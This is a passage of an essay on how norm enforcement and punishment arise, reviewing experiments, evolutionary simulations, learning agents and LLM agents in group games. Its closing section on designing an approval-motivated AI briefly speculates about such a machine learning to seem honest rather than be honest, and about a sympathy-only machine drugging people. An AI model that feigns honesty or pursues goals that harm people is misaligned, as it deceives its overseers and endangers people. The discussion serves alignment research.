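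The private grades fit his account less well. When students who had just conformed graded anonymously, they showed no sign of having become really angry, as Carol might, or of punishing for imagined approval. He could reply that a few strangers on a computer network are neither friends nor idols, so the students would have little reason to imagine their approval. That is plausible, but the same strangers' opinions were enough to change what the students said in public.

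A pilot study with 18 people suggests a limit on false enforcement. The simulated tasters praised the wine with vinegar in it and criticised the untainted wine B, but the participants rated wine B a full grade higher. Willer and colleagues conclude that people may need some doubt about their own judgement before mild social pressure can make them conform, let alone enforce. They also point out that the students lost nothing by giving a bad grade.

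Giving a critic a low rating also made a person's own praise look more sincere. In a third study, 45 students read about a man or woman, called A, who had publicly praised Sokal's passage. In one version, A then rated a fellow admirer's competence at 8 out of 10 and a critic's at 3. In the other, A gave both of them 5. The students guessed what A had written about the passage earlier in a confidential questionnaire. Their guesses averaged 7.73 out of 10 when A had marked the critic down and 6.31 when A hadn't. Students who disliked the passage were no more likely than the others to suspect that A was pretending.

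This bears on the earlier worry that hypocrites would make punishment worthless as a signal. If observers don't easily see through false enforcement, a norm could long survive with few sincere supporters. But people despise hypocrites once they find them out. Live Science's *The Evolution of Moral Outrage*, an opinion piece about the 2016 *Nature* study, suggests that the signalling theory can explain why, even though a hypocrite's punishments may still be useful to society. By punishing others for what he does himself, a hypocrite claims a trustworthiness he lacks.

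### Volunteers who look suspicious

In each of Willer and colleagues' studies, the critics judged their peers on request, but most people who scold a queue-jumper do so unasked. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017), in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, argue that this can change how others see them. Staying neutral when asked for a verdict seems to condone the offence, but a person nobody has asked can stay silent without giving that impression, so people may wonder why she speaks up.

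They tested this with online participants in the United States, 509 in one study and 574 in another. Participants read about six new college students who discussed whether their college should ban alcohol. Five opposed the ban in public. An accident then exposed the sixth as a supporter, and the administrator announced that one other student had also supported the ban in a confidential questionnaire. In some versions, the exposed student muttered that he was quite sure who the other supporter was. In others, he didn't say this and none of the students had met before, so nobody had much reason to fear an accusation.

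One of the five opponents then either condemned the exposed student's opinion or didn't. In some versions the administrator had asked for this opponent's verdict, and in others the opponent interrupted to give it. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how likely he was to secretly support the ban.

| | Asked, and condemned the opinion | Asked, and called all opinions equally valid | Not asked, and condemned the opinion | Not asked, and stayed silent |
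|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accusation likely** | 4.62 | 6.74 | 6.02 | 4.77 |
| **Accusation unlikely** | 4.23 | 6.32 | 4.49 | 5.47 |

When the administrator had asked for a verdict, condemning the opinion made the student look more sincere, whether or not anyone had hinted at an accusation. This replicates Willer and colleagues' result with much larger samples. When nobody had asked, the effect depended on whether an accusation seemed likely. If it did, interrupting made the student look more suspicious than keeping quiet would have. If it didn't, speaking out didn't make him look more suspicious, and it made him look significantly more sincere when he gave a reason based on principle.

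Volunteers therefore run the greatest risk when false enforcement is most tempting. Suppose a group of teenagers suspects that one of them secretly owns skinny jeans. A boy who suddenly starts mocking skinny jeans may convince the others that he owns them. If they had no suspicions, they would probably take the same mockery as a sign of good taste.

Kim and Zuckerman Sivan think suspicion may lead people to enforce norms less often. But their participants only judged fictional students and never had to decide whether to speak up themselves. Suspicion might not stop someone who fails to anticipate it, and the teenagers and wine lovers Byrnes describes are not always good at guessing what others think.

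### Conditions for approval to sustain punishment

ScienceBall concedes that approval can keep enforcement going "for a while", which seems reasonable for mild criticism. People lose little by giving a bad grade or making a sarcastic remark, and they can expect some credit for it from an audience that shares the norm and can see that the target deserved it. They may get this credit without believing in the norm, especially if someone has asked for their opinion.

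The evidence is weaker for costlier punishment. In Barclay's fourth study, justified punishers earned about as much as others who had contributed the same, so the extra trust roughly repaid what they had spent on punishing. Barclay points out that punishers can hardly profit from a single trust game. If punishing reliably brought in more than it cost, people who planned to keep the money entrusted to them would punish too, and observers would have to stop trusting punishers. In lasting relationships, an honest punisher can recover her costs over many exchanges, while a cheat loses his partners after the first. Approval should therefore sustain risky punishment best among people who will keep dealing with one another.

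None of these experiments can show how punishment began, because the participants had all grown up among people who scold and punish.

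## Whether enforcement can start in a group that has none

Researchers simulate groups in which punishment is rare or hasn't begun, because they can't raise people who have never seen anyone punished. Political scientists and biologists have built such simulations since the 1980s, mostly with populations that evolve. Computer scientists have added simulations whose members learn from experience.

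### Paying for enforcement and expecting approval for it

Most of the evolutionary models address a different problem from ScienceBall's. It is the one the esteem theorists raised when they asked who would take the trouble to scold the neighbours for littering. Economists usually call this the second-order free-rider problem, and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a study of artificial agents in a group game, calls it a second-order dilemma. A second-order free-rider bins her own litter but leaves the scolding to her neighbours.

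Suppose, with invented numbers, that whenever one of ten neighbours scolds a litterer, all ten gain 2 each and the scolder loses 5. The group gains 15 in total, but the scolder ends up 3 worse off while the other nine are each 2 better off, so all ten may wait for someone else to do it.

Enforcement is hard to start in a group that has none because people expect disapproval for scolding. In the toy model with four friends, a woman who had never seen anyone punished expected to lose 5 by scolding a liar. Even if scolding took no effort or risk, she would expect to lose 4, because she would still think that most of her friends would take her for a bully. Approval can give her a reason not to leave the scolding to others, but only once she expects to receive it.

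Evolutionary models do not include expectation, because their individuals inherit a tendency to punish and random mutation can produce the first punishers. Researchers can use the models to test whether those punishers would survive and multiply while everyone else benefits without punishing anyone.

### Punishing those who fail to punish

The political scientist Robert Axelrod built one of the earliest of these models in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). Each of 20 simulated players has a level of boldness, which determines how readily it cheats when others might see. Each also has a level of vengefulness, which is the chance that it punishes a cheater it has seen. Cheating earns a player 3 points and takes 1 from every other player. A punishment takes 9 points from the cheater and 2 from the punisher. The players begin with random levels of both traits, so some are vengeful at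 the start. The most successful players leave the most offspring, whose traits occasionally mutate.

When vengeful players were common, boldness was a disadvantage and cheating declined. But players who left the punishing to others avoided losing 2 points each time, so vengefulness tended to decline as well, and cheating could then return. Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations each. The outcomes varied, and some runs ended with a great deal of cheating and hardly any punishment.

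He then added what he called a metanorm, under which players also punished anyone who saw cheating and did nothing. The punisher and the punished lost the same amounts as they did when the punishment was for cheating. In all five runs of this version, the players established a norm against cheating.

Axelrod recognised that the metanorm works only if the players are vengeful enough at the start, and his payoffs show why. Suppose that only one of the 20 players ever punishes, and that everybody sees another player cheat. Without the metanorm, she loses 2 by punishing him. With it, she must also punish the 18 bystanders who did nothing, and she loses 38 altogether, so the metanorm makes matters much worse for anyone who tries to be first. In a group where everyone else always punishes, the metanorm does solve the free-rider problem, because a bystander who does nothing saves 2 but loses 9 to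 each of 18 others, or 162.

Even Axelrod's favourable result is fragile. José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt his model in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005) and could get the opposite result by running it for longer, slightly changing some of the numbers, or replacing arbitrary assumptions. Barclay's students also showed little sign of a strong metanorm, since they hardly ever punished a generous player for failing to punish.

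### Punishment that can enforce anything

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson reached a more general result in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). Members of their simulated groups choose whether to cooperate and then whether to punish. Some follow a "moralistic" strategy: they cooperate, and they punish both those who don't cooperate and those who don't punish. If punishment is severe enough, this strategy can persist once it is common. Punishment can sustain any behaviour that people would otherwise avoid in the same way, whether or not it benefits the group.

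Suppose that wearing a heavy hat makes a person 5 points worse off, and that each punisher takes 1 point from anyone who is bareheaded. Wearing the hat is then the better choice in a group with six punishers, but not in a group with four. The calculation doesn't depend on what the hat is for. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) cites Boyd and Richerson for the point that a shared sense of what is appropriate can stabilise bad behaviour as well as cooperation.

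This helps explain why fashions and taboos last, but not how a group acquires its first six punishers. If there are only two, they punish bareheaded people at a loss to themselves, and nobody puts on a hat. Leibo and colleagues define a norm as a convention of approving or disapproving of something, and they hold that people keep up a convention because of precedent. A group in which nobody has ever expressed disapproval therefore has no precedent for doing so.

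Boyd and Richerson also describe an easier case, in which one member gains so much from everyone's cooperation that coercing all the others by herself is worthwhile. Punishers can then persist without a metanorm, alongside people who cooperate only when somebody punishes them. This is most likely in small groups, where there are fewer people to coerce. It also fits Byrnes's idea that people first punish over their own losses, because the punisher acts for her own benefit and would do so even if nobody else punished.

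### How a few punishers might spread

Researchers later looked for conditions in which punishers could increase from small numbers. In *Via Freedom to Coercion* (2007), Christoph Hauert, Arne Traulsen and colleagues modeled a joint enterprise that people could stay out of. Their simulated population contains contributors who don't punish, contributors who do, defectors who take part without contributing, and loners who stay out and live on a small but secure income. Individuals tend to copy whoever is doing well and occasionally switch strategy at random.

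If everyone has to take part in a joint enterprise, defectors usually prevail. If people can leave, a population of defectors doesn't last, because an enterprise to which nobody contributes leaves people worse off than living alone. Loners take over, and a few contributors can then do better than the loners by working together. Sometimes these contributors are punishers. A punisher among contributors has nobody to punish and so loses nothing by being willing to do it, but any defector who joins them does badly. Punishers are therefore in the majority most of the time.

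Leaving is a realistic option for people who can forage alone, and the model doesn't assume that the group already punishes. But its rules direct punishment at defectors, whereas low contributors in Barclay's study often punished the people who had punished them. Punishers might do worse in a model that allowed such revenge.

In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (2010), Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles proposed a model in which each punisher gives up a little to signal that she is willing to punish, and goes ahead only if enough others have signalled too. Punishers also lose less each as more people join in, as when five hunters confront a thief instead of one hunter alone. In this model punishment can spread when it is rare, and it raises the group's average payoff when it spreads.

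Punishers who coordinate avoid the harm of fighting alone, but each still needs other punishers in her group. Suppose groups of 20 are assembled at random and it takes three punishers to act. If one person in 20 is a punisher, a given punisher has about a 25 per cent chance of having at least two others in her group. If only one in 100 is, her chance falls to about 1.5 per cent. Rare punishers therefore do much better if they tend to live near one another, as relatives do.

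The model also assumes that everyone understands the signal. In a real group, someone would have to make the first threatening gesture, and others would have to recognise it as an offer to punish a thief together. Anger over personal losses could have provided that gesture. A man who has just lost his meat scowls and raises his voice whether or not he means to recruit anyone, and companions who have lost meat to the same thief can see that he is ready to fight.

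*The Emperor's Dilemma* (2005), by Damon Centola, Robb Willer and Michael Macy, comes closest to addressing the disagreement between Byrnes and ScienceBall. It models norms that nearly everyone privately dislikes. A few true believers follow the norm and press others to follow it. The rest are disbelievers, who give in if their neighbours press them hard enough and may then start pressing others themselves.

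When everyone could see everyone else, a few believers could not start a cascade of support. But when people responded only to their immediate neighbours, a cluster of believers could win over the people around them, who then influenced their own neighbours. Adding connections between distant parts of the network made this harder, because people who might have given in could see others who hadn't.

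In the model, a handful of people with another motive can recruit a majority who care mainly about what others think. This is close to ScienceBall's account, in which something other than approval starts enforcement. However, Centola and colleagues assume the believers' zeal rather than explaining it. They also assume that disbelievers respond to pressure by enforcing the norm, so the model doesn't explain how anyone first learns that enforcing a norm will satisfy the people who care about it.

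### Why people would want approval at all

A reader asked Byrnes why evolution had favoured Approval Reward over sociopathy, which Byrnes thinks involves little or no Approval Reward. He answered that a perfectly rational planner wouldn't need the reward. If such a planner wanted allies for a raid, he would try to fit in only when that helped. Real people, especially young ones, often don't think of a useful step or can't be bothered to take it. Someone who enjoys being liked will make useful friends anyway, though he will also worry about other people's opinions when those opinions don't matter.

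Byrnes compares this with pain. People who can't feel pain are often very careless about injuries, even when they know the damage will have consequences later. Knowing this apparently protects them less well than wanting to avoid the injury now would.

Byrnes suggests that approval is useful because people want to keep someone they like around and tend to go along with his plans. Wanting approval also leads people to follow norms, many of which exist for good reasons that are hard to see. Only the benefit of following norms requires norms to exist already. A hunter whose companions enjoy his company could receive food and help in a group with no rules. Approval Reward could therefore have evolved before enforcement, so Byrnes doesn't have to explain each by the other.

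Evolution would not necessarily have favoured punishing for approval. In a simulation like Axelrod's, punishing someone reduces the punisher's reproductive success by 2. The pleasure of imagining her friends' admiration might make her willing to accept that loss, but the pleasure itself doesn't give her more offspring. Her tendency to punish will spread only if admiration brings her a material benefit, such as the extra trust that some of Barclay's punishers received. Approval Reward can therefore explain why an individual doesn't leave punishment to others, but it doesn't solve the evolutionary version of the free-rider problem.

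Some evolutionary psychologists argue that sociopathy is an advantage as long as it is rare, because others become wary only when sociopaths are common. Byrnes is mildly sceptical, because he thinks people who have lived and worked together for years learn one another's characters whether they are wary or not. He knows of no good evidence for the theory, but his own answer, though plausible, is also untested.

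### Agents that learn to punish with the group

A program that learns by trial and error has to discover what follows from punishing, so it can face the problem of expectation as well as that of cost. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) put groups of such agents into two simulated worlds. In one, the agents gather berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it occupies, so the group does best if it plants only one. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. All of them would rather eat than plant.

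The agents can zap one another with a beam. A first hit freezes the victim for 25 time steps and marks it. A second hit before the mark fades removes the victim from play for another 25 steps and costs it 10 points.

Each agent also has a classifier, a network that receives a record of everyone's zapping and learns to predict whether the group would zap an agent in a given situation. Vinitsky and colleagues then built in a motive to punish as the group does. An agent that zaps another receives

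- +α if its classifier puts the chance of group disapproval at 0.5 or more
- −β if its classifier puts that chance below 0.5

An agent receives no extra reward for not zapping. In the main experiments β was twice α, so an agent that zapped carelessly would lose reward overall unless the classifier disapproved of at least two thirds of its targets.

In this design, if no agent ever zapped another, the classifiers would learn that the group approves of everything. Any agent that tried zapping would then lose β, so the motive to punish as the group does would keep punishment from starting.

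Punishment did start, because the agents had other reasons to zap. At first they acted more or less at random. They could also gain by freezing a rival that was about to take a berry, and Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the earliest pattern may simply have been zapping likely competitors. The built-in motive then amplified whatever weak pattern had emerged, which the paper calls a "bandwagon" effect. Selfish aggression provided the examples and a social motive organised them, which resembles Byrnes's two steps.

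The counts of zapping support this reading. In the berry game, ordinary learning agents already zapped one another often. Agents with the built-in motive did so about as often but earned more. The motive led them to zap the same targets, so an agent could avoid punishment by planting the colour that most others planted.

The group didn't always settle on a good colour. If the agents happened to plant blue berries early on and punish those who planted nothing, the group could end up growing blue, even though every agent preferred either red or green. So Boyd and Richerson's conclusion that punishment can stabilise any behaviour also holds for agents that learn.

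Vinitsky and colleagues tested parts of the design in their other game, in which agents have to agree which kind of pollution to clean up. When each agent learned only from the zapping it saw firsthand, groups did better than groups of ordinary learners but not as well as groups with a public record. Gossip might similarly help people by giving each of them more examples than they could witness themselves.

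When the classifiers kept learning throughout the game, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. This may be because successful punishment removes the behaviour it punishes, leaving the classifiers with no new examples. They then forget what the group disapproved of, and the behaviour returns. Vinitsky and colleagues avoided this by stopping the learning after a fixed time. If people forget in a similar way, enforcement might fade even where everyone still wants approval, so ScienceBall's "for a while" could apply for a reason unrelated to hypocrisy.

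However, these agents don't want approval in Byrnes's sense, because a punisher's reward never depends on what other agents think of it. The programmers instead built in a motive closer to the intrinsic wish to punish that Sripada and Stich propose.

### Practising on pointless rules

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021), in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, gave their agents a simpler reason to punish. Eight agents at a time gather berries worth 4 points each. One kind is poisonous, and 100 time steps after an agent eats it, each further berry is worth only 1 point to that agent. The delay makes it very hard for an agent to work out which berry was responsible.

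In some versions of the game, the poisonous berry is taboo. Eating one marks an agent with a colour change that the other agents can see but it can't. If an agent fires a punishing beam at an unmarked agent, the shooter loses 20 points and the target loses 35. If the target is marked, the shooter gains 15 points instead. Agents don't know any of these rules at the start.

An agent that shoots others without checking whether they are marked gains reward on average only if more than four in seven of its targets are marked. The agents first learned to stop shooting unmarked agents, then became better at punishing marked ones, and only then learned to avoid the taboo berries. Where no berry was taboo, shooting others never brought a net reward and the agents gave it up fastest. They also never learned to avoid the poison.

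The most surprising result was that agents spent less time poisoned when they had a "silly rule", a taboo on a harmless berry, as well as the useful taboo. Köster and colleagues explain that chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence, so pointless rules give agents more practice at enforcing the important one. To avoid violations, though, agents have to learn about each berry separately.

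The silly rule raised the group's total earnings only during the middle of training, and every successful punishment still lost the group a net 20 points. Across 15 separate populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more early on later spent much less time poisoned (r = −0.79). In populations with both taboos, the correlation was weaker (r = −0.50) and just short of statistical significance.

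Practice on harmless violations makes Köster's agents better at punishing harmful ones. ScienceBall didn't consider this role for harmless violations, and instead described a habit spreading by mistake from harmful acts to fashions. An earlier model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which Köster and colleagues discuss, is closer to the problem of expectation. Its agents had to estimate whether their group had enough members willing to punish. Silly rules could help there too, presumably because frequent minor offences reveal who is willing.

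Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown how norms emerge. They decided which berries were taboo, marked the offenders and gave punishers 15 points, nearly the value of four berries. If we treat those points as a stand-in for approval, the simulation starts with ScienceBall's difficulty already solved, because the group reliably rewards punishment and its members only have to learn that it does.

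### Agents that have read about punishment

The learning agents of 2021 started with no knowledge, but many artificial agents now run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing. Leibo and colleagues point out that such a model has already learned, without anyone programming it in, that a candy wrapper on the floor is less likely to belong to someone than a cellphone is. It has probably also learned, from many descriptions of scolding, fines and revenge, that people punish what they dislike.

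These agents are therefore poor models of a group that has never seen punishment. But they can show whether knowing about punishment is enough to produce useful enforcement. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents played the kind of group game that Fehr and Gaechter used with people. The chance to punish did not increase cooperation among agents of any size tested.

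Some of the agents punished the most generous contributors in the first round, before the players had any history with each other. People sometimes punish generous players too, but often because those players punished them first. None of the motives in the debate explains the agents' behavior. The generous contributors had made them richer, so the agents had no loss to be angry about and no victim to pity, and it is hard to see whose approval they could have expected. Knowing about punishment evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will punish the people a human group would blame, although a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, did tend to punish low contributors instead.

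In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, agents chose each round between a group whose members could sanction one another and a group without sanctions, a choice similar to that of Hauert's loners. The study found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, became free-riders. Careful reasoning about their own payoffs may have led them to notice that they could leave enforcement to others, in which case understanding the situation better would make the second-order problem worse.

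*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) returns to Boyd and Richerson's 1992 model. The paper's agents face the diner's dilemma, in which friends who split a restaurant bill equally are each tempted to order something expensive. The researchers describe up to four of the model's strategies to the agents in ordinary language and track how the mix of strategies changes. This is a more realistic way to study whether punishment lasts, but the researchers still supply the first punishers, as in the original model.

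### A machine that never sees an enemy

The problem of how enforcement starts arises again when Byrnes considers what to build into a machine. Fixing its friend-or-enemy setting permanently at "friend" would leave it with Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, but without the anger that his reply to ScienceBall puts at the start of enforcement.

Sympathy could fill part of the gap, and Byrnes expects it to be enough for standing up to bullies. But he doesn't want a powerful machine to act on sympathy alone, because one that cared only about making people feel good might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. He hopes Approval Reward would restrain the machine by making it proud of respecting people's wishes and norms. So the machine would probably need to learn norms from people, and might learn to enforce them too.

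A machine that learned from human life could discover what punishment means without ever feeling angry, because novels and internet forums are full of people getting angry with one another. ScienceBall's objection applies to a group that starts without any enforcement, but a machine that joins human society enters a group that already has it.

Even so, the machine would enforce norms differently from people. Suppose it can scold a liar in front of Doris, who prizes honesty. Suppose also that its rewards follow the rough formula for Byrnes's circuit, which multiplies the other person's pleasure by the friend-or-enemy setting and by arousal. Doris's admiration is worth 4. The liar's displeasure is −3 for a mild scolding and −6 for a harsh punishment. Arousal is 1 for an ordinary liar and 3 for an important one. The setting is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy.

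| | A person who sees the liar as an enemy | A machine that sees everyone as a friend |
|---|---|---|
| **Mild scolding of an ordinary liar** | +7 | +1 |
| **Harsh punishment of an ordinary liar** | +10 | −2 |
| **Mild scolding of an important liar** | +13 | −5 |

An angry person enjoys punishing more the harsher the punishment is, and only things like fear of reprisal hold her back. The machine only scolds mildly, which seems much better, but it also lets a powerful liar off because his disapproval deters it too strongly. Without anger, a machine motivated by approval could become stricter with ordinary people than with powerful ones.

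Observers might also learn less from a machine's rebukes than from a person's anger. If they know that the machine never gets angry, they may suspect that it criticises liars to impress them. Byrnes has a related concern. He thinks a machine trained on the approval of particular people would more easily learn to seem honest than to be honest, since people react to how it comes across. Denouncing liars would be one way to seem honest.

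Byrnes himself worries that fixing the setting could make the machine worse at reading people. In his model, a person registers someone else's feeling through her own, so a machine that had never been angry would have nothing to connect with the concept of anger. It might still recognise a furious face, as it might any other object, and predict what the person would do, but the anger would not register with the part of the machine that produces social rewards. The machine would then be weakest at reading anger, the emotion from which, on Byrnes's account, people learn what punishment means.

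Byrnes considered including spite at a very low level, or only temporarily during training. He has since added the option of leaving it out and finding another remedy that doesn't imitate the brain. One way to do this would be to find the machine's concept of anger inside its network and label it directly, so that the machine wouldn't have to learn the connection by being angry. Byrnes leans towards such methods, though he thinks they would benefit from a detailed model of human emotions, which nobody has.

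If a machine's anger is only temporary, its ability to recognize anger in others may not last. The classifiers in Vinitsky's agents seemed to forget what the group disapproved of once the examples stopped. Similarly, a machine whose setting moved permanently to "friend" after training would have no new anger of its own to learn from, and it might gradually stop registering anger in others. Its designers could prevent this by freezing what it had learned, as Vinitsky and colleagues did, but then it could not get better at reading the people it met later.
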